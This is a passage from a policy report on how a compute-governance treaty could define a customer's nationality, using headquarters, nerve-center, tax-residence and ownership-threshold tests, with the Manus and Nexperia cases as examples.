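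BIS did not say in its May 2026 guidance how large a share makes an owner a parent, or whether a company can be a parent through a veto or a contract instead of shares. Its suspended Affiliates Rule sets a 50 percent threshold, but for a different purpose. Two careful exporters could therefore classify the 40 percent company differently. They can at least ask BIS, but under a treaty two governments might each be certain of their own interpretation.

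The gap can also occur higher in the ownership chain. Investco owns 60 percent of the invented customer Meridian, so it is Meridian's parent on any ordinary reading. But the Shenzhen firm owns only half of Investco, so Investco has no majority owner. If only a majority owner counts as a parent, Investco is Meridian's ultimate parent. Assuming Investco's managers work in Singapore, its headquarters does not make Meridian Chinese.

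If the Shenzhen firm bought one more percent of Investco, the chain would continue to Shenzhen and Meridian would count as Chinese. The purchase might change little in practice, because the Shenzhen firm already appoints Meridian's chief executive and can veto its budget. Even without the purchase, an official might classify Meridian as Chinese because managers in Shenzhen direct its work, but that would depend on how the official determined where Meridian's own headquarters is.

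To use this gap, a group would have to break the ownership chain by finding a partner willing to take half of a holding company. A genuine partner would also take half the profits, so this would cost far more than registering a new company. But the group would not have to move any engineers, and a friendly partner might not ask for much say in how the company was run.

The formula also refers to a parent *company*, so it does not cover individual owners, who have no headquarters. If a Chinese businesswoman personally owns all of a Singapore company and has it run from Singapore, the company is not Chinese under the formula as worded. That may well be the right result if she has moved to Singapore and works for herself, but it would be wrong if she were holding the shares for a group in Beijing.

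### When it pays to be American

In the same November rule, BIS used the headquarters test to favor companies as well as restrict them. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion more likely than in most countries. They do not need this license if the chips are for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in the United States. The exempt shipments must be reported, and according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the reports are monthly.

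The AI Diffusion Rule was a precedent. Companies headquartered in a favored list of countries could apply for a "universal" authorization to build data centers across most of the world, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Companies headquartered elsewhere, other than in D:5 countries and Macau, could get only a "national" one. Under both rules, two companies planning identical data centers on neighboring plots could face different paperwork because of where their head offices were.

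The exemption reverses the customer's incentives. Under the China provisions, a company gains by showing that neither it nor its parent is Chinese. In the five countries, it gains by showing that either one is American. The word "or" therefore makes the restriction broader and the exemption easier to obtain. These invented buyers, all ordering chips for a data center in Malaysia, show the effect of the formula as BIS words it in the rule's summary:

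| Buyer | Own headquarters | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Covered by the China restriction? | Exempt from the Malaysia license? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary of a California group | Malaysia | United States | No | Yes |
| California subsidiary of a Malaysian group | United States | Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing group | Malaysia | China | Yes | No |
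| California subsidiary of a Beijing group | United States | China | Yes | Yes |

The last buyer is both Chinese and American. The exemption would help it little, since its supplier would still need a license because of the Beijing parent. The Malaysian group's California subsidiary does benefit, because it can order the chips without the license its Malaysian owners would need to order them directly. A data center developer in Malaysia might therefore find it worthwhile to open a real head office in the United States, or to sell a majority of its shares to an American partner. BIS may want some of this, because American courts can easily reach American managers. But "United States" in a company's records could then reflect the rule as much as the business.

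A buyer's American headquarters does not determine who uses the chips either. Oracle would qualify for the exemption, which depends on the buyer's headquarters, when it sent chips to its own data centers in Malaysia. If those data centers then served Tencent above the threshold, section 744.24 would still apply, because it depends on the customer's headquarters.

BIS can treat one company as both Chinese and American without much difficulty, because its officials check whether the company is Chinese when they apply the restriction and whether it is American when they apply the exemption. An official completing a treaty notice, however, has to decide which state to write down. Drafters who borrowed the US formula would have to replace its "or" with an order of priority, or give the form two lines. With two lines, the notice for Glomfjord could list Singapore for Spring's own headquarters and,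 if the Financial Times is right about who owns Spring, China for the headquarters of its ultimate parent.

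## Deciding where a headquarters is

Officials need to know where a company has its headquarters to fill in either line. A company whose board meets in one country while its executives work in another could plausibly name either country, and a company that has just moved may have strong ties to both its old and new countries. US chip rules have relied on the word "headquartered" since 2023, so they are the obvious place to look for a definition.

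### What BIS has explained

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for nearly all of the American chip industry's revenue, asked BIS what it meant by "headquartered." The association wanted to know whether the term referred to something simple and objective, such as the place of incorporation, or called for a "multipart, subjective 'nexus' kind of test" that weighs a company's links to a country.

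The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had answered other questions about the rule less than three weeks earlier, in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). One answer concerns a hypothetical company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." So BIS accepts that a company can operate in one country and have its headquarters in another, but it gave no method for determining which country has the headquarters.

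In the same document, BIS lists nine items an exporter must include in a notice under License Exception NAC, such as the chip's performance, the quantity and the end user. The headquarters location is not on the list, although it can be the reason for filing. The exporter determines that location before filing and does not have to show how.

BIS can hardly have meant the place of incorporation, because its formula would then miss the Chinese groups with Cayman Islands parents.

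In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the subject in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule on which chip designers a factory could trust. Officials vetting a company were to consider "the location of the company's headquarters and its principal place of operations," which again suggests two different places. But the rule's introduction describes one group of trusted designers in two ways. One passage requires them to have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and not to be "located in" China. Another requires them to be "in" Taiwan or those countries and not to have their headquarters in China. A Taiwanese firm with a design office in Shanghai might fail on the first wording and pass on the second.

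The rule is more helpful on why headquarters matters. BIS excluded companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent from its approved lists because they risked "facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to chip factories. If the worry is that a government can pressure the people who run a company, officials should care much more about where those people are than about the company's stated address.

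The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) mostly raised technical points about chips in its comments on this rule. It also asked BIS to let wholly owned subsidiaries of approved American companies share their parent's approval regardless of location, arguing that the parent is responsible for the checks. With this request, the industry hoped to benefit from the same ultimate-parent idea.

More recent explanations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) add little. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) answers only one question, about which chips the guidance covers. The introduction to its November 2026 remote access rule repeats the headquarters formula without explaining it. The rule also amends *Part 772*, the glossary of the export regulations, so an exporter should check it before relying on the ordinary meaning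 of "headquarters". Companies can also ask BIS again by submitting comments, which Morrison Foerster says are due by January 19, 2027.

Treaty drafters have older material to borrow from, because courts and tax authorities have argued about the same question for more than a century.

### The declared head office

The easiest approach is to accept the company's own statement of where its headquarters is. A listed company normally gives a head office in its annual report, and companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) give the address of their "principal executive offices." A provider can find this address in minutes, and an official abroad will find the same one.

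A private company may not publish where its headquarters is. Singapore's companies registry records a registered office, but that address may belong to a filing agent. The provider would have to ask the customer, which might have good reason to name Singapore. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that American officials have investigated over its links to China, says its headquarters is there.

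An official who relies on companies' declarations can end up with more than one headquarters, or none, even when the declarations are honest. TikTok has described Los Angeles and Singapore as its global headquarters. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, told investors in 2021 that it had no headquarters because its employees could work from anywhere.

### The place where executives work

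The US Supreme Court chose a more demanding approach in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010). Federal courts can hear certain lawsuits between citizens of different states, and by statute a company is a citizen of both the state that incorporated it and the state where it has its "principal place of business." Two Californians had sued Hertz, the car rental company, in a California state court over its treatment of employees. Hertz wanted the case in federal court and argued that its principal place of business was in New Jersey, where it had its head office.

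The lower courts counted Hertz's business activity in each state. California had 273 of Hertz's 1,606 rental locations and about a fifth of its revenue and full-time employees, well ahead of any other state, so the courts treated it as a California company. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this method. California has the most people of any state, so counting activity would assign many national companies to it.

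The justices held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center," the place from which its senior officers "direct, control, and coordinate" its activities. This will normally be its headquarters, unless that is only an office where the board meets, with directors who have traveled there for the occasion. Because it expected some companies to cheat, the Court said judges should look for the place of actual direction if the claimed nerve center turns out to be a mail drop, a bare office with a computer or the site of an annual retreat. An address on an SEC form is not enough to prove where the nerve center is.

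The Court admitted that its test would sometimes give odd results. A company could do most of its visible business in New Jersey but count as a New York company because its top officers worked there. A company whose officers work in several places and coordinate online is even harder to place, although the justices thought judges could usually find one center of overall direction.

Applying this test requires knowing where the chief executive and the heads of finance and engineering work, and who approves spending. The company holds nearly all of this evidence, in employment contracts, calendars and internal messages. In an American lawsuit, the party that wants the case in federal court has to prove where the nerve center is, and a judge can order the company to hand over documents. A compute provider can only ask the customer for them. The provider's login records may show where the customer's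 engineers are, but their bosses may never log in.

Governments hold some evidence that a company would find difficult to fake, including work permits, personal tax records and border crossings. Singapore could check whether an executive has permission to work there, and China could check whether the same executive has spent the year in Shenzhen, but neither would ordinarily share its findings with the other or with a compute provider in Norway.

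The test has a weakness when it is applied to holding companies. In *Johnson v. SmithKline Beecham* (2013), a federal appeals court considered a company that did little except own shares in other businesses. Its board met every quarter in Delaware, usually for less than half an hour. The court found that its nerve center was in Delaware, because short meetings were enough to direct a company with so little to do. The ultimate parent of a large group is often a similar holding company. A Chinese group might therefore move its parent's nerve center by holding a few short meetings in Dubai each year, while the executives who run the group stayed in Beijing. A treaty could prevent this by telling officials to look for those executives, even if the parent does not formally employ them.

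### The place of effective management

Tax authorities face a problem much closer to the one in treaty notification. One country may tax a company as a resident because it is registered there, while another does so because its managers work there. The two countries need to agree on where the company is resident to avoid taxing the same profits twice.

Many tax treaties follow a model published by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Until 2017, the model treated a company resident in two countries as resident only in the one where it had its "place of effective management." The OECD's commentary describes this as the place where people make, in substance, the key management and commercial decisions for the whole business. A company can have several places of management but only one place of effective management at a time.

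A company's place of effective management sounds like its nerve center and will often be the same place, but tax officials have tended to give the board more weight. Until 2008, the OECD's commentary on its model tax treaty suggested that effective management would ordinarily be where the most senior group, such as the board, made its decisions. Singapore's tax authority still treats the location of board meetings on strategy as a key factor in deciding whether a company is resident.

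China's tax administration took a different line in a 2009 notice on companies that Chinese businesses control but register abroad. It treats such a company as resident in China if all of these conditions hold:

- The senior managers responsible for daily operations work mainly in China.
- People or bodies in China make or approve its financial and personnel decisions.
- Its main assets, accounts, company seals and minutes are in China.
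- At least half of its voting directors or senior executives usually live in China.

The two governments most likely to disagree about a Singapore customer already use different facts to decide where a company is headquartered. Even if each applies its own approach conscientiously, they could both claim the same company or both disclaim it.

The OECD changed its model in 2017, partly because companies had used dual residence to avoid tax. The two countries' tax authorities now try to agree on a single residence case by case. They consider the place of effective management, the place of incorporation and any other relevant factors, such as where the chief executive usually works. If they fail to agree, the company loses the treaty's tax relief except where the authorities decide otherwise. Many treaties still contain the older rule, which the OECD kept as an option.

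Case-by-case agreement would stop Norway and Britain from permanently recording the same customer under different states, but reaching agreement could take longer than the lease. The approach works in tax partly because a company loses money while its residence is unsettled, which gives it a reason to share its records. A compute customer would lose nothing, and might be happy to have no settled nationality. Drafters who borrow the 2017 approach should therefore add a default, such as recording both states until they agree on one.

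The evidence of where a headquarters is consists of board minutes, travel records, accounts and descriptions of who decides what. The company holds these documents and may have to show them to tax officials, who normally keep them confidential. A provider could still ask the customer for a certificate of tax residence, which Singapore issues to companies it considers resident. This would be stronger evidence than the customer's word, although it reflects only one government's opinion.

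### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as researching a topic or building a website. The startup Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025. Xiao Hong had founded the company in China, where most of its staff worked, and its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. According to press reports, it had about 120 employees in China, moved about 40 core technical staff to Singapore and laid off most of the others.

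The group kept many ties to China after the move. Its founders were Chinese citizens who had developed the original technology in China. Chinese investors, including Tencent, still held shares, and the group still had companies registered in China.

On each reading, though, the headquarters had moved to Singapore. The company declared its head office there, its senior officers worked there, and they presumably made the main decisions there too. An official might have hesitated for a few weeks during the summer, while some executives were still preparing to move, but by the autumn Singapore was the right answer.

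Washington seems to have become more relaxed about Manus during 2025. In May, before the move, Semafor reported that the US Treasury was asking about an investment in the company led by Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm. The Treasury restricts some American investment in Chinese AI companies, and its rules cover a company if any of its headquarters, principal place of business or place of incorporation is in China. Using three tests spares officials some arguments about what "headquarters" means, because a company that doesn't meet one test may well meet another. In December, Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. American officials did not publicly object.

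In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from leaving the country. On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. The commission acted through the office that reviews foreign investment in China for security risks, in effect treating an American company's purchase of a Singapore-based business as a foreign investment in a Chinese one.

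The Manus case shows that a government can keep a great deal of influence over a company after its headquarters has moved abroad, through the founders, their families and whatever the company built before it left. BIS was concerned about this kind of pressure in January 2025. The case does not show that Manus secretly kept its headquarters in Beijing, so a notice that listed only "Singapore" would have been accurate. But it would have left out the Chinese government's remaining influence, which other governments most wanted to know about.

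Under the nerve center test, the reported Chinese travel ban could also have the strange effect of moving the company's headquarters back to China, if it forced the founders to run the company from Beijing for long enough.

### How long the old nationality should last

If a move takes effect at once, a group can change its nationality just before a large lease. Manus relocated its core team within a few months, and a company planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on compute could easily afford to do the same. If the old nationality never expires, the records will eventually be wrong. Founders who left China ten years earlier, perhaps because they disliked its government, would still count as Chinese.

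American tax law handles a related problem without a time limit. When an American company moves its legal home abroad, the US still taxes the new parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it and the group lacks substantial business in the new country. The regulations define substantial business as roughly a quarter of the group's employees, assets and income. A company can therefore change nationality immediately if it has enough business in the new country, but may never be able to if it doesn't.

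That approach suits a tax authority, which can demand accounts. A provider would find a fixed period much easier to apply. For example, the form could ask for any previous headquarters within the last three years, as well as the current one. Manus would then have appeared as "Singapore, formerly China" until the middle of 2028. Three years is a guess, but a period of about that length would outlast a training run, which usually takes months, so a group could not hide a run by quickly moving its headquarters. It would also cover more than half of a five-year lease like Tencent's. A company that had genuinely moved would have to fill in an extra line on the form, which is a small burden unless governments begin to restrict companies because of their previous headquarters.

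The treaty would also have to specify when the three years begin. The company chooses when to announce a move, and could claim that it happened long ago. A safer starting point is the date when a government or provider first received evidence, such as work permits, that the senior executives had relocated. For leases already running, the provider should add the new headquarters to the record and keep the old one.

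### Three readings of Meridian

Meridian has not moved, but its board and its managers are in different countries. If it declares its Singapore address as its head office, a provider that relies on declarations will record Singapore as the location of Meridian's headquarters.

Under the nerve center test, the better answer is China. The managers who direct Meridian's budget and engineers work in Shenzhen, and under *Hertz* a board that meets in Singapore does not outweigh them. However, American judges generally look at a subsidiary's own officers, even when its parent gives them instructions. If the Shenzhen managers are on the Shenzhen firm's payroll and Meridian's chief executive has an office in Singapore, Meridian could argue that its nerve center is in Singapore.

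Meridian's place of effective management could be Singapore or China. Singapore's officials would look first at where the board meets. China's might look first at where the managers are, but Meridian may not satisfy the 2009 notice, since it is unclear whether a Chinese business controls the company and its minutes are probably kept in Singapore. Under the OECD's 2017 text, the two governments would have to negotiate.

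An American chip supplier does not have time for that. If it knows about the managers in Shenzhen and its shipment would take Meridian's provider above the compute threshold, it would be wise to apply for a license.

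## Ownership thresholds

The supplier might get an answer sooner by asking who owns Meridian, because nobody would have to find out where its managers work. An ownership threshold attributes a company to an owner whose share of it reaches a set percentage, often 50%. An official takes the list of shareholders, adds up the holdings that count and compares the total with the threshold.

Half of a company's votes is a natural threshold, because anyone with more than that can normally outvote everyone else. But many shareholders are companies with shareholders of their own, so the total depends on how the official counts a stake held through several companies. US sanctions officials have dealt with this problem for years.

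### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "blocked" people and companies. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on the list and generally may not do business with them. A blocked person could easily evade these restrictions by trading through a new, unlisted company, so OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends the block to any company in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, "individually or in the aggregate, directly or indirectly."

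An owner has an indirect stake when it holds shares through another company. "In the aggregate" means that OFAC adds up the stakes of different blocked owners, so a company counts as blocked if two unconnected blocked owners hold 25 percent each.

In most sanctions programs, OFAC's test is based only on ownership. A blocked person who owns 30 percent of a company does not bring it under the rule, even if that person runs it. OFAC advises Americans to be careful with such companies because it may later add them to its sanctions list.

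Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) explains that OFAC treats each company in an ownership chain as either blocked or not blocked. If a blocked company, A, owns half of B, and B owns half of C, then B is blocked because of A, and C is blocked because of B, even though A's economic interest in C is only 25 percent. If the chain continued in halves for three more companies, the last one would still be blocked, although A's economic interest in it would be about 3 percent.

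A company can also escape blocking under OFAC's rule when a blocked person, A, has a large interest in it. If A owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, and B owns the other 60 percent of C, A's economic interest in C is about 69 percent. OFAC disregards B's stake because A owns less than half of B, so C does not count as blocked.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS has its own blacklist, the Entity List, which names companies and people that sellers generally need a license to supply. Until 2025, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries, which BIS had to find and list one at a time.

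On September 29, 2025, BIS adopted the Treasury's ownership threshold in the Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule, which BIS has since suspended, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties owned 50 percent or more. It applied the same threshold to parties on a list of military end users and to certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions, and it added together ownership stakes across all of these lists.

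In one of BIS's examples, one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent. Their combined stake is 50 percent, so C is subject to the same license requirements as the more heavily restricted of the two owners. C owns 50 percent of Company D, and BIS counts that whole stake, as OFAC would, so the rule covers D too.

Even careful readers can get this arithmetic wrong. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China, asked BIS to publish a method, and an error in the council's own example supports that request. In the example, one listed company owns 30 percent of a customer, and a second listed company owns half of a firm that owns another 25 percent. The council multiplied the 25 percent by one half and got a total of 42.5 percent, below the threshold. By the logic of BIS's example, the half-owned firm's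 25 percent should count in full, which makes the total 55 percent.

BIS says a seller that knows a listed company owns part of its customer has an "affirmative duty" to determine the percentage. If the seller can't, it must apply for a license unless an exception applies, and the application must explain how it tried to find out. If BIS then establishes that the listed owners hold less than half, it returns the application and tells the seller that no license was necessary.

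The seller has to treat an unknown ownership percentage as if it were above the threshold. A provider that only had to notify could instead write "Chinese shareholder, share unknown" and go ahead with the rental.

### From "listed" to "headquartered in China"

The OFAC and BIS ownership rules depend on whether the owner is on a list, regardless of its nationality. A subsidiary of an unlisted Beijing group therefore falls outside the BIS Affiliates Rule even if the group owns all of it. A treaty could keep the ownership calculation but apply it to nationality, so that a customer would belong to state P if companies headquartered in P owned 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. The drafters would need a parallel phrase, such as "nationals or residents of P," for human owners.

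This substitution makes it harder to evade controls by selling a company to an unlisted buyer, which can take the company outside a list-based rule. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications group, sold its Honor phone brand in 2020, after BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List. The buyer was a consortium that included the Chinese government, and BIS has never listed Honor, according to Egypt Independent. A nationality test would classify Honor as Chinese both before and after the sale, because the buyers were also Chinese.

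The drafters would also have to say how far up the chain of owners an official should look. Under the sanctions rules, an official who finds a listed owner need not check who owns that owner. A nationality test should likewise stop at the first company headquartered in P. ByteDance said in a 2024 court petition that its founder owned 21 percent of the company, its employees another 21 percent and global institutional investors 58 percent. An official who looked past ByteDance's Beijing head office to its shareholders might not find a Chinese majority, and ByteDance's subsidiaries would then not count as Chinese, the nationality that the other parties most wanted to record.

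The harder problem is that every owner has a nationality, whereas few owners are on a blacklist. If two owners each hold half of a company, OFAC reaches the same result whether one or both of them are listed. A nationality test would assign the company two nationalities if one owner were Chinese and the other Singaporean, as Meridian's shareholders show.

### Forty percent or seventy

The Shenzhen firm owns 10 percent of Meridian directly and half of Investco, which owns 60 percent of Meridian. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives the Shenzhen firm 10 + (0.5 × 60) = 40 percent, so Meridian does not count as Chinese at a 50 percent threshold. The light-switch method attributes Investco's entire stake to the Shenzhen firm, which brings the total to 10 + 60 = 70 percent and makes Meridian Chinese.

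The Singaporean individual owns the other half of Investco and has just as good a claim to it:

| Way of counting | Shenzhen firm | Singaporean individual | Malaysian fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply down the chain | 40 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Count a half-owned company in full | 70 percent | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Count a half-owned company in full, after the Shenzhen firm sells the individual one share of Investco | 10 percent | 60 percent | 30 percent |

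Multiplication gives shares that add up to 100 percent, with nobody reaching half, so Meridian has no nationality. Under the light-switch method, the shares add up to 160 percent and Meridian is both Chinese and Singaporean. Changing "50 percent or more" to "more than 50 percent" would remove the double answer, since two owners can't both have more than half. But nobody would then own Investco under the test, leaving the same gap that Meridian could already use under the US headquarters formula.

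The last row shows that a very small share sale can change Meridian's nationality. Suppose Investco has 1,000 shares and the Shenzhen firm sells one of its 500 to the Singaporean individual. The firm now owns 49.9 percent of Investco, which is below the 50 percent threshold, so only its direct 10 percent of Meridian counts. Meridian is then classified as purely Singaporean, even though the Shenzhen firm can still appoint its chief executive and veto its budget.

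By multiplication, the same sale would reduce the Shenzhen firm's interest from 40 percent to 39.94 percent. Multiplication avoids this sudden drop, but a group can use it to understate its control. If a Chinese group owns 51 percent of a holding company that owns 51 percent of a customer, it can outvote everyone at both levels, yet multiplication puts its interest at 26 percent. The group could bring in outside investors at each level and look like a minority shareholder while still controlling every decision.

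For notification, the light-switch method, which counts an ownership stake either fully or not at all, seems the better choice because other governments care more about who can decide how the compute is used than about who receives the dividends. Listing two nationalities on a form is also less of a problem than listing none. The method is weakest when a stake is exactly half, since a half-owner can block decisions but can't force them through.

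The Shenzhen firm could also sell its half of Investco in equal parts to five unrelated companies, each of which would then own 10 percent. Investco would no longer count as Chinese under a test applied to each owner separately. The treaty could instead add together the stakes of owners from the same state, as OFAC does for blocked persons. Investco would then still count as Chinese if all five buyers were Chinese, but not if each came from a different country.

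Adding owners' stakes together is easier to justify for a blacklist than for a nationality test. OFAC has a reason to distrust each blocked owner, so a stake split between two of them is no less worrying than the same stake held by one. Five Chinese companies with small stakes may have nothing in common except their country, and may never vote together. The US-China Business Council made a similar complaint about the Affiliates Rule, which restricts a company with two unrelated listed owners at 30 percent each, even though neither controls it. The rule does not restrict a company whose only listed owner holds 49 percent and has special rights over its operations.

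### Lower thresholds and passive investors

BIS asked for comments on whether 50 percent was too high. It already treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for more checks, and it can individually list a company that falls below the threshold.

A threshold of 25 percent would make the one-share sale useless. The Shenzhen firm would have to sell more than half of its stake in Investco to fall below the threshold, whichever counting method the official used. But the Singaporean individual and the Malaysian fund would also reach 25 percent, so Meridian would have three nationalities.

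At 10 percent, the Shenzhen firm's direct holding would be enough by itself, and many investors with little role in running a company would count too. Prosus, an investment company based in Amsterdam, has for years held more than a fifth of Tencent. A 10 percent threshold would make Tencent and every subsidiary it owned Dutch as well as Chinese. A startup with venture capital from five countries could have five nationalities, and the treaty body would count the same chips five times, once in each state's total, unless someone corrected for it.

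A passive investor may not know that the company rents compute. Drafters could exempt investors who have no board seat and no special rights, but the provider would then need to see the shareholders' agreement as well as the list of shareholders, and the test would no longer be simple arithmetic. A simpler remedy is to print the percentage beside each state. Readers learn more from "China 70, Singapore 60, Malaysia 30" than from the three names alone, provided the treaty explains why the figures add up to more than 100.

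### New companies and twenty thousand old ones

BIS justified the Affiliates Rule mainly as a way to stop evasion. It was concerned that listed companies could set up new foreign companies and deceive exporters into supplying them, and that its officials would always have another new company to list.

BIS listed Shanghai Biren Technology, which designs AI chips, together with more than half a dozen of its affiliates. Kharon, which researches corporate ownership for companies screening their customers, found that Biren then launched new subsidiaries that the listing did not cover. A 50 percent rule would cover them from the day they were founded, if Biren owned at least half of each.

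An ownership threshold would not cover every new company run by people connected to a listed party. Kharon reported that seven days after BIS listed Beijing E-Science, a supplier of laboratory equipment, its chairman founded another firm at the same address. He owned the new firm personally and was not on the Entity List himself, so the firm had no listed owner. Kharon also found that two days after BIS announced the rule, a British businessman on the list transferred one of his companies to his daughter and an associate in equal shares. The timing suggests he may have been trying to avoid the rule, but share records can't show whether he kept any say in the company or was simply arranging his family's affairs.

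WireScreen (2025) gives the most precise count of the companies affected. Using ownership records as of October 18, 2025, it identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities under the rule, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List itself. The larger figure includes companies that had closed or lost their registration, and WireScreen did not say how many were still active. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. WireScreen also has an interest in reporting a large number, because it sells data for screening Chinese companies.

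The US-China Business Council repeated the figure of 20,000 a few weeks later without naming a source, so its figure may well have come from WireScreen. China and Russia have most of the affected subsidiaries, but Kharon counted hundreds more in places such as the European Union, Britain, Singapore and Japan.

BIS expected only 245 additional license applications a year. The two figures can both be right, because most small Chinese subsidiaries never order anything covered by American export rules, and a seller who expects a refusal may not apply.

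### Nexperia

The best-known company to come under the rule was Nexperia, a Dutch firm based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips carmakers use in very large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, owns Nexperia through Yuching, a Hong Kong company. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but the listing did not yet extend to Nexperia because it was legally separate.

By June 2025, American officials had reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia needed to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and separate further from Wingtech to avoid US controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German regulators scrutinize Nexperia transactions amid US export pressures* (2025). Van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025) reports, based on a court ruling and a minister's letter to parliament, that Zhang resisted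 changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as fully Dutch.

The day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law, to take powers over Nexperia. China then imposed an export control on all of the company's Chinese sites, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). The rule was only one reason for the Dutch intervention. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes efforts to secure an exemption from the rule and to counter actions by Zhang and the shareholder that threatened the company's stability.

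All of this happened before the rule had much direct effect on Nexperia in the Netherlands. BIS had given sellers a grace period of about two months for shipments to allied countries, and it suspended the rule before that period ended. The prospect of being treated like Wingtech was enough to cause an international dispute over Nexperia's nationality. A notice that named China as the home of Nexperia's owner would not have threatened its supplies.

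The court proceedings that followed show that even "own" needs a definition. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang and put all but one of Yuching's shares under an administrator. Yuching kept one share so that it could attend the general meeting and receive shareholder information, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. Wingtech still had the economic interest in Nexperia but had lost the votes. If Nexperia had rented AI chips at that point, it would have counted as Chinese under a threshold based on economic interest but as Dutch under one based on votes.

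In February 2026 a Dutch court ordered an investigation into the chipmaker Nexperia and kept its existing measures in place (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). In November it further restricted Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or a minority stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Under a 50 percent ownership threshold, the size of that stake could determine whether Nexperia still counted as Chinese.

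### Six weeks in force

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that China agreed in return to suspend broad new export controls on rare earths and related measures. The BIS suspension covers the subsidiaries of every listed company, including those with no connection to China.

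The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through January 10, 2027. On the same day, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links to the latest round of trade talks. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in January.

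The two governments agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for other concessions, so the suspension is not evidence that the threshold failed. The threshold also got little testing, because the rule was in effect for only six weeks and allied countries had a grace period. BIS has not yet responded to the public comments, which contain most of the practical objections.

### The cost of finding out

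American companies that sell to China objected above all to having to trace ownership themselves. The US-China Business Council argued that reliable data on owners cannot be obtained in some jurisdictions, and that vendors were charging six-figure fees for screening tools that were not ready. Its members were pausing ordinary sales, including sales of medical supplies, because they could not rule out a listed owner. The council thought BIS was handing intelligence work to firms that lacked the government's resources.

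The council's members lose money when they lose Chinese customers, so it had a strong incentive to emphasize the burden. But BIS conceded part of the point, acknowledging "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" in some places and saying that checking owners could take longer than checking names against a list. It expected sellers to manage because many already screened for OFAC's rule.

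BIS also said it could hold exporters liable for a forbidden sale even if they did not know who owned the buyer. The council replied that this contradicted the regulations, which prohibit "knowingly" supplying a restricted party. It proposed that sellers should not be liable if they had collected registry extracts, a report from a data provider and a sworn statement from the customer, and had found nothing that contradicted them. They could then rely on the result for 365 days.

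Much of this burden comes from the number of transactions. An exporter of laboratory supplies may have thousands of customers and earn only a few hundred dollars from some of them. A compute provider would have to screen only the customers whose rentals were large enough to require notification, and for a data center like Glomfjord that could mean one company with a contract worth many millions. A six-figure screening bill would be tolerable for a contract of that size. But spending more would not help if the customer's shareholders were registered in a jurisdiction that kept its records closed.

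## Control and joint ventures

Control is the power to decide a company's important matters, by whatever means, and a control test assigns a compute customer to the state of whoever has that power. Even a complete list of shareholders may not show who that is. An investor with a small stake may have the right to appoint the chief executive, and a business partner with no shares may direct the company through a contract.

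### An English company in wartime

British judges turned to control during the First World War, when most of them could not accept the result of relying on the place of incorporation. Continental Tyre was an English company that sold tires made by its German parent. The parent held 23,398 of the company's 25,000 shares, and other Germans held all the rest except one. The company's secretary, a German-born British subject living in England, held that share. Once the war began, all the directors were in Germany.

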